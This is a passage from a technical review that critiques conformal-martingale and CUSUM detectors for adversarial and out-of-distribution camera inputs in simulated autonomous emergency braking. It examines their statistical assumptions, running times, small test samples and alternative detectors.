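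This mixture depends only on the product of the p-values, so their order makes no difference. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) describes it as one of several designs that gain from small p-values, and proposes a more flexible bet that takes its shape from the p-values.

### Adding up the evidence from frame to frame

The last stage is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector, a standard tool for noticing that a signal has changed. It keeps a running total $S$:

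$$S_1 = 0, \qquad S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta\right)$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold τ, then resets $S_t$ to zero. Subtracting the allowance δ at every frame keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The floor at zero prevents an hour of normal driving from building up a large negative total, which an attack would have to cancel before it could trigger an alarm.

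Cai and colleagues write this rule with $M$ in place of $\log M$, but use the logarithm in their experiments because $M$ becomes so large. The two versions are quite different detectors. For example, suppose that $N = 10$, δ = 12 and τ = 80, as in their setting, and that all ten p-values are equal and stay the same from frame to frame.

| All ten p-values | log M | Change in S per frame | Frames until the alarm |
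|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.6 | none (S stays at 0) | never |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | none (S stays at 0) | never |
| 0.01 | 19.0 | +7.0 | 12 |
| 1/2,040 | 43.6 | +31.6 | 3 |

If p-values stay at the smallest nonzero value that 2,040 calibration images allow, the detector raises an alarm after 3 frames, or 0.15 seconds. If they stay at 0.01, it takes 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds. Steady p-values of 0.05 never raise an alarm, because $\log M$ is then 7.7, which is below the allowance of 12. If the sum used $M$ instead of $\log M$, these p-values would add about 2,100 in the first frame and trigger the alarm immediately.

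The total starts to grow only when the p-values fall below about 0.026. An input can therefore stay among the most unusual 3% of normal images for the whole drive without an alarm, which an attacker who knows the settings could exploit. In the attacked runs, Cai and colleagues measured an average delay of 6 frames at these settings, which corresponds to steady p-values of about 0.004.

The allowance δ and the threshold τ have no probabilistic meaning. Cai and Koutsoukos chose theirs with a simple search for values that kept the average delay below 25 frames. For ten reconstructions, the three braking studies use allowances from 4 to 12 and thresholds from 40 to 156. With the values Cai and colleagues used in 2021 (δ = 4 and τ = 40), steady p-values of 0.05 raise an alarm after 11 frames.

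### Ten scores from one image

Cai and colleagues argue that the ten reconstructions are independent draws from one distribution, so the ten p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The martingale needs p-values with both properties at once, and these never have both. For a given image, the draws are independent but the p-values are not uniform, because an image that is hard to reconstruct yields ten small ones. Each p-value is uniform across all normal images, but the ten are then not independent, because they all depend on how hard the same image is to reconstruct.

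For example, about 5 seconds into a normal run with no attack, the speed-limit sign that the VAE could not reconstruct was in view. While it was visible, the p-values fell and the martingale grew. Ten poor reconstructions of the same sign are really one piece of evidence, but the martingale counts each as separate evidence.

An extreme case gives an idea of how much this can matter. Suppose the ten reconstructions of an image are nearly identical, so that all ten p-values equal the same uniform number $u$. The average of the combined bet over normal images is then

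$$\kappa^{10}\int_0^1 u^{10(\kappa-1)}\,du$$

which is infinite for every κ up to 0.9. A fair bet would average 1. In this case $\log M$ exceeds the allowance of 12 whenever $u$ is below 0.026, which happens on one normal frame in 38. With truly independent p-values, it could happen on at most six normal frames in a million.

The real detector lies somewhere between these cases, depending on how much its reconstructions of the same image differ. An engineer could measure that difference on the calibration set in minutes, but the braking studies do not report it. The low number of false alarms in their tests is therefore a result of tuning δ and τ on the simulator, and martingale theory does not predict how many would occur elsewhere.

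### When the p-value is zero

If a new image scores higher than every calibration image, the formula gives a p-value of zero. The factor $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$ is then infinite, so $M$ and the running total are also infinite and exceed any threshold. Under exchangeability, one normal image in 2,041 also scores higher than all 2,040 calibration images, which is about 35 images an hour at 20 frames a second.

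The usual remedy is to count the new image as a member of its own comparison group:

$$p = \frac{|\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}| + 1}{n + 1}$$

Bates and colleagues use this form, which makes the false-alarm bound exact. The smallest possible p-value becomes 1/2,041, and an attack that scores above every calibration score triggers an alarm after 3 frames. The published Vanderbilt algorithms use the uncorrected formula. Their code presumably replaces p-values of zero with some small number, which affects how soon the alarm is raised. Using one in a million, for example, gives a $\log M$ of 99.0 and an alarm after a single frame.

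*Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection* (2018) proposes adding bets instead of multiplying them, because the betting factor has no upper limit and so standard bounds on how far a martingale can drift do not apply.

With the correction, the size of the calibration set also limits how strong the evidence can be. Cai and Koutsoukos had only 127 calibration images for their tests with lines painted on the road. With the corrected formula and ten reconstructions, no image in those tests could have given a $\log M$ above 20.9.

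### Neighbouring frames

The CUSUM detector in effect counts each frame as new evidence, but a road sign stays in view for many frames. Five seconds into a normal run, the car has slowed to about 28 km/h, so it covers less than 5 m in 12 frames. If the sign keeps the p-values at 0.01 for those 12 frames, the detector raises a false alarm with δ = 12 and τ = 80.

Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge the correlation between frames when they describe the deep SVDD detector. They compute its martingale over a sliding window of the latest $N$ frames and assume that within a short window the frames differ mainly by random disturbances and noise. That assumption may hold for half a second on an empty road, but it fails when a sign enters the picture or when the car is braking, because the view then changes steadily rather than randomly.

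The same question applies to the calibration images. A normal run has about 140 frames, so 2,040 consecutive frames would come from about 15 runs. If the images were gathered that way, the calibration set would be closer to a sample of about 15 approaches to an obstacle than to a sample of 2,040 independent scenes.

Even independent frames would not give independent p-values, because every frame is ranked against the same calibration scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the dependence is always positive. If the calibration set contains unusually low scores, every later p-value tends to be too small. Bates and colleagues put the correlation between two such p-values at $1/(n+2)$. This is tiny, but its effect adds up in Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of many p-values. They found that when test images outnumber calibration images three to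 one, a Fisher test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a true rate of about 20.5%. The braking system passes that three-to-one ratio after five minutes of driving.

### Running times

Repeated reconstructions account for almost all of the VAE detector's running time. The table gives median times per frame, in milliseconds, from the 2020 study of adversarial examples and the 2021 study.

| Reconstructions per frame | 2020 | 2021 | 2021, with relevance weighting |
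|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.0 | 12.0 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 38.0 | 21.0 | 26.7 |
| 20 | 76.5 | 42.8 | 48.0 |

Twenty reconstructions take longer than the 50-millisecond period on the 2020 hardware, so the detector would have to skip every other frame, and an alarm that needs three frames of evidence would take 0.3 seconds instead of 0.15. In 2021 the median processing time fits within the period, but a control system has to meet its deadline every time. The slowest frame took 49.1 milliseconds without relevance weighting but missed the deadline with it, at 54.8 milliseconds.

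These times also exclude any delay from competition for the processor. The braking system's networks need about 4 milliseconds, and *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) points out that earlier work on speeding up such detectors ignored the case where they share hardware with the control system's networks.

Much of the computing time looks avoidable. The 2021 study runs the whole model once per reconstruction, although the encoder gives the same distribution every time. Running the encoder once and decoding all the codes in one batch should be considerably faster. It is also unclear how much the extra reconstructions contribute, because the ten scores are dependent.

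### Combining the scores before ranking them

*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) avoids the independence problem by combining errors before computing a p-value. Its detector applies several random transformations, such as rotations, to an image, measures how badly a network recognises each transformation, and adds these errors into a single score. It scores every calibration image the same way, then computes one p-value. The errors for an image can depend on each other in any way, because the calibration images' scores contain the same kind of dependence.

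Detection still improves despite this. For Carlini–Wagner attacks on one classifier of small colour photographs, using five transformations instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.917 to 0.959. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

The same change would repair the VAE detector, which would average the errors of ten reconstructions for the new image and for each calibration image, then rank the averages. One frame would then provide little evidence. A single p-value of 1/2,041 gives a mixture martingale of 35, so $\log M$ is 3.6, whereas the original design turns ten such p-values into a factor of nearly $10^{19}$. With $\log M$ this small after the change, an allowance of 12 would suppress every alarm, so δ and τ would need new values.

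An engineer who prefers to keep separate p-values can merge them with a rule from *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) that is valid however the p-values depend on each other. The best-known rule is to double their average. Ten p-values of 0.01 then give a combined p-value of 0.02, which is weaker evidence than any one of them and much weaker than a $\log M$ of 19.

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) scores short video clips instead of single frames. The detector applies one of five transformations to a 16-frame window, such as reversing it, shuffling it or leaving it unchanged, and a VAE predicts which one was applied. Wrong predictions suggest that the motion is unlike the training data. This can reveal a camera that has frozen on one image. The VAE detector of Cai and Koutsoukos performed poorly on that fault because each frozen frame looks normal. An attacker who replays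 old footage would exploit the same weakness.

CODiT handles calibration better than the braking studies because it takes only one window from each recorded drive, which keeps the calibration windows independent. But it then computes twenty p-values for each test window and combines them with Fisher's method, which assumes the p-values are independent. The proof relies on independent alterations and independently sampled calibration windows, but does not account for all twenty p-values sharing the test window.

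The weather experiments used 13 calibration drives, so no single p-value could fall below 1/14, or about 0.07. Fisher's method combines twenty p-values of 1/14 into a value below one in ten million, but if the twenty rise and fall together, the correct combined p-value is still about 0.07. In a separate check with five p-values, the average false-alarm rate matched its nominal level, but that check used about 862 overlapping windows for calibration, unlike the setup in the proof. Kaur and colleagues concede that their bound covers one window at a time, and that a guarantee for a whole sequence would need a new calibration set for every input.

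### Guarantees for a whole drive

A CUSUM detector can at best guarantee a long average time between false alarms, and on a long enough drive it will eventually raise one. A stronger guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Ville's inequality gives such a limit. If a gambler makes fair bets without restarting, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%.

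*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds a monitor with this guarantee on a fixed calibration set. It extends earlier work in which the gambler pays a small tax on every bet, large enough to cover the possible error in the calibration scores. The paper adds a new gambler at every time step, each with a share of the initial money, so that a long normal period does not use up the money needed to detect a late change. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples, the monitor detected changes two to five times faster than earlier conformal martingales.

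The stronger guarantee delays the alarm. With 2,040 calibration images and a standard 95% error band, the stake can grow by a factor of at most 1.89 per frame, so reaching 100 takes at least 8 frames even with perfect bets. Not knowing when the attack will start adds a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time already elapsed, and Liu and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can avoid it. After an hour of driving, the total delay is roughly 25 frames, or 1.25 seconds, which is longer than the 0.9 seconds available when an attack begins 10 m from the obstacle.

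The proof also assumes that normal scores are independent draws from one distribution, but scores from camera frames are not. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap. It reuses one frozen set of reference scores, does not prove that the bets stay fair, and presents its false-alarm rates as measurements on the streams tested. The braking studies should have described their rates the same way.

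*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) drops the exchangeability assumption. Its monitors use betting to test a model's predictions of the next state given the past, so successive observations may depend on each other as long as the model accounts for that dependence. This requires a good model of the dynamics, which is harder to obtain for camera images than for speed and position.

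Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, question whether unusual inputs are the right thing to monitor, because a controller may handle them well. Their monitor instead predicts the vehicle's path a few steps ahead and raises an alarm if a collision looks possible. It uses adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the safety margin after each prediction that proves too optimistic and requires no assumptions about the data.

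That guarantee applies only to the long-run average. With their settings, at most 10% of predictions should exceed the margin, but over a 140-frame braking run the theory only limits the share to 25%. The monitor also assumes error-free knowledge of the vehicle's state and of every obstacle. An attack on the distance network corrupts that knowledge, so the monitor cannot replace the detector.

A more practical option for the braking system is to calibrate on whole runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots by using complete successful trajectories to set an alarm threshold for each time step, so only the trajectories need to be exchangeable, not the frames within them. An engineer could record the highest CUSUM total in each of 99 normal braking runs and set τ to the largest of these 99 totals. A new normal run would then raise a false alarm with probability at most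 1%, even if its frames or reconstructions depend strongly on each other.

One false alarm in 100 approaches is still too many for a car. Reducing the bound to one in 10,000 takes 9,999 normal runs, or about 19 hours of simulated driving. Collecting that many runs on real roads, in all the conditions the car will meet, would be much harder.

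## Tests against attackers who ignore the detector

The Vanderbilt group's tests against attacks used about 100 runs each, far fewer than such a bound would need. All assumed Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker, and the detector caught every attack.

### FGSM on the braking system

Cai and colleagues simulated 100 normal approaches and 100 attacked ones. In each attacked run, the one-step FGSM attack with a step of 0.02 and a target of 100 m began at a random frame between the 20th and the 60th. They stopped each run at the first alarm and counted the frames since the attack began.

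In one attacked run plotted to the end, the attack began after 1.2 seconds, and the network's error grew to almost 20 m. The controller braked too little, and the car was still moving when it reached the stopped car. The detector raised its alarm within 10 frames (half a second). The alarm was not connected to the brakes, so the run does not show whether a warning would have prevented the crash.

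At all six settings tested, the detector raised no false alarms in the 100 normal runs and detected all 100 attacks; only the detection delay varied.

| Reconstructions per frame | Allowance δ | Threshold τ | Average delay (frames) | Average delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 7 | 23 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 62 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 12 | 80 | 6.0 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 18 | 120 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
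| 20 | 20 | 280 | 9.0 | 0.45 |

The first setting raised no false alarms in roughly 14,000 normal frames, even though it is more sensitive and needs only a single frame with $\log M$ above 12 to raise an alarm. The attacked images must have scored far above the normal ones, so this attack was easy to detect. Cai and colleagues tried only one step size. A weaker attack, with a step of 0.01 or 0.005, might have shown where the detector starts to fail.

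All six average delays also end in .0, which is suspicious. The group's rain tests gave averages such as 17.91 and 19.30 frames. If the delays had varied freely from run to run, the chance of all six averages ending in .0 would be about one in a million. Unless Cai and colleagues rounded the averages, nearly every attacked run triggered the alarm after the same number of frames, so the 100 attacked runs were close to one case repeated 100 times.

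The random starting frames leave out the most dangerous attacks. At the steady deceleration of a normal run, the car is about 73 m from the obstacle at frame 20 and 35 m at frame 60, so no attack began in the last 35 m. Chen and colleagues found the largest distance errors within 20 m of the obstacle.

For the attacks that Cai and colleagues did test, the delays look short enough for the car to stop in time. At frame 60 the car is moving at about 55 km/h and covers about 7 m during the longest average delay. It could then still stop by braking moderately, at about 4.3 m/s². But that delay was measured with 20 reconstructions per frame, which was too slow to process every frame on their hardware. Skipping every other frame would increase the delay to about 0.9 seconds, which is all the time available when an attack begins 10 m from the obstacle.

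The experiment has no control for pixel noise either. CARLA's rendered images probably contain much less noise than a real camera's, so a VAE trained on them might give a high score to any speckle of ±0.02, whether or not it changes the distance estimate. Adding random speckle of that size to normal images would show whether it does. If the speckle alone set off the alarm, the perfect detection rate would be weak evidence that the detector can tell attacks from harmless noise, and the detector would probably raise false alarms with a real camera at dusk.

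### What zero errors in 100 runs can show

Suppose the detector misses a fraction $q$ of attacks and the runs are independent. The chance of no misses in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 runs, $q_{\max}$ is 2.95%, so a detector that misses one attack in 34 could plausibly pass this test. The same bound applies to false alarms. The 100 normal runs add up to about 12 minutes of driving, and a false alarm in 3% of them would mean about 15 an hour. Lowering either bound to one run in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without an error.

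Even these bounds are valid only if the thresholds were fixed before the test. Cai and Koutsoukos had searched for values of δ and τ that met a target delay in the rain tests, and neither study mentions separate runs for tuning and testing. If Cai and colleagues tuned the six settings on the 200 runs they report, the zeros partly result from the tuning and the 3% bound does not hold. This may not matter much here, because the attacked images scored so high that almost any threshold would have worked, but it would matter for a subtler attack.

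Near-identical runs are the more serious problem. A hundred repetitions of one case can show that the detector reliably catches it, but they don't bound the detector's performance against attacks that use a different step size or method, or that start later.

### Black lines on the road

Cai and Koutsoukos tested a physical attack on the end-to-end controller that comes with CARLA. The controller learned from 14 hours of recorded human driving and acts ten times a second. The attack, designed by other researchers, paints two black lines on the road to pull the car off its path. Cai and Koutsoukos used a right-hand corner, where the controller was known to be more vulnerable, and varied the position and angle of the lines over 105 runs. The car crashed in 69 of them, and the detector raised an alarm in all 105.

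The paper reports no attack-free runs for this controller. A detector that raised an alarm on every drive would also score 105 out of 105, so the result means little without a false-alarm rate.

There are reasons to expect a high false alarm rate. The training and calibration data came to 633 images, about a minute of driving at ten frames a second. They covered two kinds of weather, both at noon, and three manoeuvres: turning left, turning right and going straight. Cai and Koutsoukos split the images at random into 506 for training and 127 for calibration. If many of the images were neighbouring frames, most calibration images had a near-duplicate in the training set. The calibration scores would then be too low, and an ordinary new drive would look abnormal by comparison.

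The detector was also set to be sensitive in the run that Cai and Koutsoukos plot, where the allowance δ is 1. With ten reconstructions, the running total grows if p-values stay below about 0.18, whereas at the braking system's allowance of 12 they must stay below 0.026.

In 36 of the 105 runs, about a third, the lines did not cause a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos's detector raised an alarm in every run, so the chance of a crash given an alarm is 66%, the same as across all these runs. The detector therefore cannot distinguish harmful attacks from harmless ones. Cai and Koutsoukos raise the question of how to do so using only the images, but leave it open.

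Whether the 36 alarms were mistakes depends on how the car responds to them. If it slows down or hands over to a human, a warning about strange markings on the road is reasonable even when the controller would have handled them correctly. If it makes an emergency stop, a third of the stops in this test would have been unnecessary, each with some risk of a rear-end collision.

The detector reacted to painted lines that failed to cause a crash just as it did to lines that succeeded, which suggests that it was responding to unfamiliar paint. Skid marks or strips of fresh tar might well trigger it too. Driving past such marks would have been an easy test to add.

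### A fixed threshold for a steering network

*Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a simpler generative detector. An autoencoder trained on normal images reconstructs each frame, and the detector flags the frame if the mean squared error exceeds 0.035. The detector uses no conformal p-values and does not accumulate evidence over successive frames. The driving network is DAVE-2, a 2016 NVIDIA design that maps a camera image to a steering angle.

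Some of the attacks add naturally occurring noise. Others adapt the square, HopSkipJump and boundary attacks, three black-box methods built for classifiers. These methods need no gradients because they submit many altered images and keep the changes that move the output toward the attacker's goal. The detector had a true positive rate of 93% on these three attacks.

The threshold, a mean squared error of 0.035, is loose. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, it equals a root-mean-square error of 0.19 per pixel, or about 48 of 255 brightness levels. The perturbation in the braking test could raise the root-mean-square error by at most 0.02 unless it also changed the reconstruction. A detector with this threshold would therefore miss the perturbation on most images, except those whose ordinary reconstruction error was already close to the threshold.

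The study's run-time "false detection rate" is actually a miss rate restricted to harmful attacks. It counts attacked frames that the detector accepts as normal while the steering angle deviates. None of the four run-time measures counts alarms on normal frames, although the offline evaluation includes precision, which depends on them. Still, counting only harmful misses is a good idea, and the painted-line test would have been more informative if it had separated its runs in a similar way.

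The experiments in *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* do not support its conclusion that autoencoders can detect any perturbation, evasion or poisoning attack. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data, which is a different problem from an altered camera image, and none of the tested attacks was designed to keep the reconstruction error low.

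*Assured Autonomy in Cyber Physical Systems Using Adversarial Autoencoders*, by Potteiger, Cai and Koutsoukos at Vanderbilt, studies another generative model. The model's encoder learns to produce codes that a second network cannot distinguish from samples of the prior. "Adversarial" refers to this contest during training, not to attacks. The evaluation again used the braking system and CARLA's end-to-end controller, along with some open datasets.

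### Comparing outputs instead of reconstructing images

Cai and colleagues did not compare their detector with any other method on FGSM attacks. An obvious candidate is *VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020), which needs no generative model. It compresses an image slightly with JPEG, runs the classifier on the original and compressed versions, and raises an alarm if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much. Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues reason that compression removes fine detail that attacks often need but correct classifications do not.

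The VisionGuard paper compares its detector with MagNet, an earlier detector that also checks for a change in the classifier's output, but does so after reconstructing the image with an autoencoder. The table shows AUROC ranges over several attack strengths.

| Images | Attack | VisionGuard | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | FGSM | 0.57–0.76 | 0.52–0.73 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | PGD | 0.80–0.94 | 0.77–0.88 |
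| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | FGSM | 0.77–0.84 | 0.84–0.90 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | PGD | 0.89–0.94 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | FGSM | 0.90–1.00 | no result |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | PGD | 0.95–0.99 | no result |

On the small colour photographs, the autoencoder did as well or better. Kantaros and colleagues have no ImageNet comparison because they could not finish training an autoencoder within two weeks. This is a practical argument against generative detectors for large, varied images, though the Vanderbilt group had no trouble training a VAE on the much more uniform scenes of one simulated road.

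These figures combine detection of attacks with detection of ordinary classifier errors, because Kantaros and colleagues counted clean images that the classifier got wrong as "adversarial". On ImageNet the classifier's accuracy was 73.4%, so more than a quarter of the clean images were counted this way. VisionGuard took 80 milliseconds per ImageNet image, longer than the braking system's frame period, although Kantaros and colleagues described it as suitable for real-time use.

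The VisionGuard tests included a noise control, which the braking test lacks. VisionGuard's AUROC for telling clean images from images with added random noise was between 0.45 and 0.55 on the three image sets, which is about chance. Its alarms on attacked images were therefore not just a reaction to noise.

The method would be easy to adapt to braking. A detector could estimate the distance from both the original image and a compressed copy, then use the difference between the two estimates as its nonconformity score. The system's networks are fast, so a second pass would add little computation time. If this score caught the FGSM attacks as reliably as the VAE did, there would be much less reason to use the VAE.

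### Voting over video frames

In *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023), Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues extended VisionGuard to video and tested it on real traffic signs with adversarial stickers. Their version changes the image's brightness instead of compressing it, then takes a majority vote over recent frames. They filmed stop, yield and speed-limit signs with a phone, starting about 15 m away and moving closer over some 12 seconds. The stickers fooled the classifier, which recognised the attacked stop signs in only 1.6% of frames.

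Judging one frame at a time, the detector flagged 97.3% of attacked stop-sign frames and passed 87.4% of clean ones. Voting over 30 frames raised these figures to 99.8% and 90.4%. The threshold came from a separate set of images, which is better practice than anything described in the braking studies. However, its false-alarm rate on that set was 19%.

On clean signs, 30 votes lowered the false-alarm rate only from 12.6% for a single frame to 9.6%. Kaur and colleagues prove that a long enough vote improves any detector that is right more than half the time, provided its errors on different frames are independent. If the errors had been independent here, the rate would have fallen to about one in a million. But a clean sign that looks suspicious in one frame tends to look suspicious in the next, as the speed-limit sign did to the VAE on the braking system.

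Voting across frames can also make a detector worse. Kaur and colleagues tested a detector that smooths away digital noise and checks whether the predicted label changes. On attacked speed-limit signs, it was right for 34% of frames when it used each frame alone, but for only 11.2% when it voted over all the frames so far. The attacks used stickers, which are large and survive smoothing, so the detector made the same mistake in many frames. Accumulating evidence, as the CUSUM detector does, helps only against attacks that already produce unusual scores.

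### A classifier that has seen the attacks

*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) trains its detector on attacked images as well as normal ones. The detector takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. A transformer, a network that can relate any part of its input to any other, checks whether the views agree, and a final layer labels them as normal or as one of three known attacks. The first attack uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. The second uses electromagnetic interference to produce coloured strips, and the third digitally adds faint ghost objects within an $L_\infty$ budget of 4 or 8.

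They first measured what the attacks do to two advanced driving systems in closed loop. One of them, Transfuser, normally had a perfect driving score of 100 on a 1.1 km route with dense traffic. Under continuous blur it scored 0.13, with 11 collisions. Blurring only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, still caused two collisions and reduced the score to 36. Such intermittent attacks are hard to detect for any detector that needs several abnormal frames in a row, because the CUSUM total loses δ on each normal frame. With δ = 12 and nine or ten normal frames between attacks, even an attacked frame that added 100 to the total would have no effect left by the next attack.

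Some of the smaller effects are unreliable. Judging by the infraction counts, each setting was run only once, and the other driving system, Interfuser, sometimes scored higher under attack than without one. It timed out after 74% of the route in the normal run but finished with a perfect score under medium-strength interference.

Sahu and colleagues trained the detector on 11,210 pairs of successive views from one route and tested it on 4,450 pairs from another. It labelled every pair correctly, but they did not test it in closed loop. With no errors on the 1,780 normal pairs in the test, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17% by the same calculation as before, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second.

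The perfect score also depends on having trained the detector on the same three attacks used in the test. Chen and colleagues tested a related defence, retraining a stop-sign detector on attacked images, and found that preparing it for one attack made it more vulnerable to another. After training on patches designed for physical signs, its average precision against FGSM fell from 72.7% to 40.8%.

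Detectors that learn only from normal images avoid this dependence, at least in principle. Sahu and colleagues tried two based on kernel principal component analysis, which builds a compact description of normal image features and scores how badly a new image fits it. Both detected the blur perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but they reached only about 0.63 on the electromagnetic interference and 0.5, which is chance, on the ghost objects. Like a VAE detector, both assume that attacked images fit a model of normal data poorly. That assumption failed for the ghost objects, which stay close to the original image.

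### Reasons for leaving out stronger attackers

Cai and Koutsoukos, and later Cai et al., say that attacks designed to evade their detectors still need to be studied. Kantaros et al. and Sahu et al. argue that such attacks would be hard to carry out on a moving vehicle.

Kantaros and colleagues rely on the time attacks take to compute. On ImageNet images, FGSM took 0.17 seconds per image, PGD 8.5 and the Carlini–Wagner attack 16.4, and an attack that also has to evade a detector would take longer. But an attacker who prints a patch can spend weeks computing it beforehand, and a digital attack can reuse its work from earlier frames. Chen and colleagues tested CAP-Attack, which carries its perturbation from one video frame to the next and adjusts it as the car ahead moves. Within 20 m, it shifted the distance estimate by 29.6 m on average, nearly as much as Auto-PGD.

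Sahu and colleagues argue that evading their detector would require very precise patterns of sound or electromagnetic waves, in surroundings full of interference. This is reasonable for two of their attacks, but not for the ghost-object attack, which is digital. An attacker who can already set pixel values doesn't need to produce such waves.

The braking test was weak even as a test against attackers who ignore the detector. PGD, a multi-step attack, needs no more knowledge than FGSM, and in Chen and colleagues' tests a multi-step attack produced nearly twice FGSM's distance error at close range. If the error grows roughly in proportion to the perturbation budget, a multi-step attacker could match FGSM's error with about half the perturbation. The perturbation's direct contribution to the squared reconstruction error would then fall to about a quarter. An attacker might choose the smaller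 perturbation to keep people from seeing the changes, and would make detection harder without knowing that the detector exists.

Cai and colleagues could run a much better test without new equipment. They could fix δ and τ on one set of runs, then attack fresh runs with PGD at several budgets, starting some attacks in the last 10 m. They could report the miss rate separately for attacks that would have caused a collision. At 7 seconds a run, 3,000 attacked runs amount to less than six hours of simulated driving.

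## How an attack differs from a natural change in the inputs

The Vanderbilt detector raises the same alarm for heavy rain as for an FGSM attack, because its score measures only how poorly an image fits the training data. Rain heavier than any in the training images is a distribution shift, which is a change between training and use in the distribution of inputs, outputs or the relation between them. Most of the group's braking experiments test such shifts, and success in them is weak evidence that the detector can catch attacks.

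### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution of images $x$ and true distances $y$ can be factored in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

In their 2022 article, Cai and colleagues define four types of shift. Each changes one factor and leaves its partner fixed.

| Shift | Changes | Stays fixed | Braking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | A network trained on daylight images is used at night |
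| Target (label) | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | Traffic makes some distances far more common than in training |
| Concept | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | Every car is twice as large and twice as far away, so the images look the same |
| Label concept | $P(x \mid y)$ | $P(y)$ | Cars are twice as large, at the same distances as before |

Cai and colleagues give no braking example of concept shift, so the example in the table is hypothetical. This shift cannot be detected from images alone, because if the images have the same distribution as before, so does anything computed from them, including the reconstruction error. The VAE for regression does not help, because it predicts distance from the same image.

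The other three types overlap. Rain does not change the distances, but it changes how a car 20 m away looks, so it is both a covariate shift and a label concept shift. A target shift may contain no unusual images. If obstacles at 10 m only become more common, each image is still familiar, so a detector that judges images one at a time cannot detect the shift.

An attack that slightly changes the pixels is also a covariate shift, since the image changes but the correct distance does not. *PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) describes adversarial examples this way and compares them to testing a network on house numbers after training it on handwritten digits. Covariate shift therefore includes both attacks and natural changes such as weather. They differ in how the new images arise, because an attacker searches for images that the network gets wrong.

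### Rain, missing distances and a larger car

The CARLA driving simulator has a rain setting from 0 to 100, which changes the camera image but not the car's grip on the road. Cai and Koutsoukos trained their models at settings from 0 to 20. In their 2020 test, the setting started between 0 and 10 in each run and rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame. It went above the training range in 92 of the 200 runs.

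The VAE detector detected all 92 shifted runs at each of six settings, with at most two false alarms in the 108 normal runs. Its average delay ranged from 17.6 to 19.8 frames (about 0.9 to 1 second) after the rain passed 20. Deep SVDD also detected every shifted run, with average delays of 12.0 to 20.9 frames. In one shifted run that Cai and Koutsoukos plot, the distance error reached almost 11 m and the car hit the obstacle.

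These delays are longer than the 1 to 9 frames for FGSM, probably because rain builds up gradually while the attack starts at full strength. The rain setting rises by at most 9 points in 18 frames, so a typical alarm came when the rain was only a little heavier than in training. That is encouraging, but Cai and Koutsoukos count the delay from when the rain exceeds the training range and do not report how large the distance error was at the alarm, which matters more for braking than the delay does.

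In the 2021 study, Cai and colleagues tested three changes, with 50 runs for each. The table shows how many runs the detector missed with and without relevance weighting, for three different numbers of reconstructions per frame.

| Change | Missed without weighting | Missed with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Rain settings of 30 to 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| No training images from 15 to 45 m | 11 to 14 of 50 | 2 or 3 of 50 |
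| Car ahead twice its usual size | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The missing distances are the most informative case. The road, the weather and the car were familiar, and only the car's size in the image was new. A decoder that has learned to reconstruct large and small cars can probably reconstruct one in between, so the reconstruction error can stay low while the distance network makes large errors. An attacker aims for the same combination of an ordinary-looking image and a wrong output.

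Relevance weighting greatly reduced these misses but caused a few false alarms on normal runs in the other two tests. Cai and colleagues could not measure a false-alarm rate for the missing-distance test itself. They had retrained the model without images from 15 to 45 m, and every approach passes through those distances, so they had no normal runs to test it on. Some of the improvement may come from the weighted detector raising alarms more readily.

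The larger car shows that even a big error can be fairly safe. It filled more of the image, so the network underestimated the distance at the start of the run, which would tend to make the controlled car brake early. An attacker who wants a crash would instead make the network overestimate the distance.

### Average conditions and chosen ones

Let $m$ be 1 when the detector misses a harmful input and 0 otherwise. For natural conditions $w$ drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the relevant quantity is an average. For an attacker with budget ε, it is a maximum:

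$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[m(w)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\| \le \varepsilon} m(\tilde{x})$$

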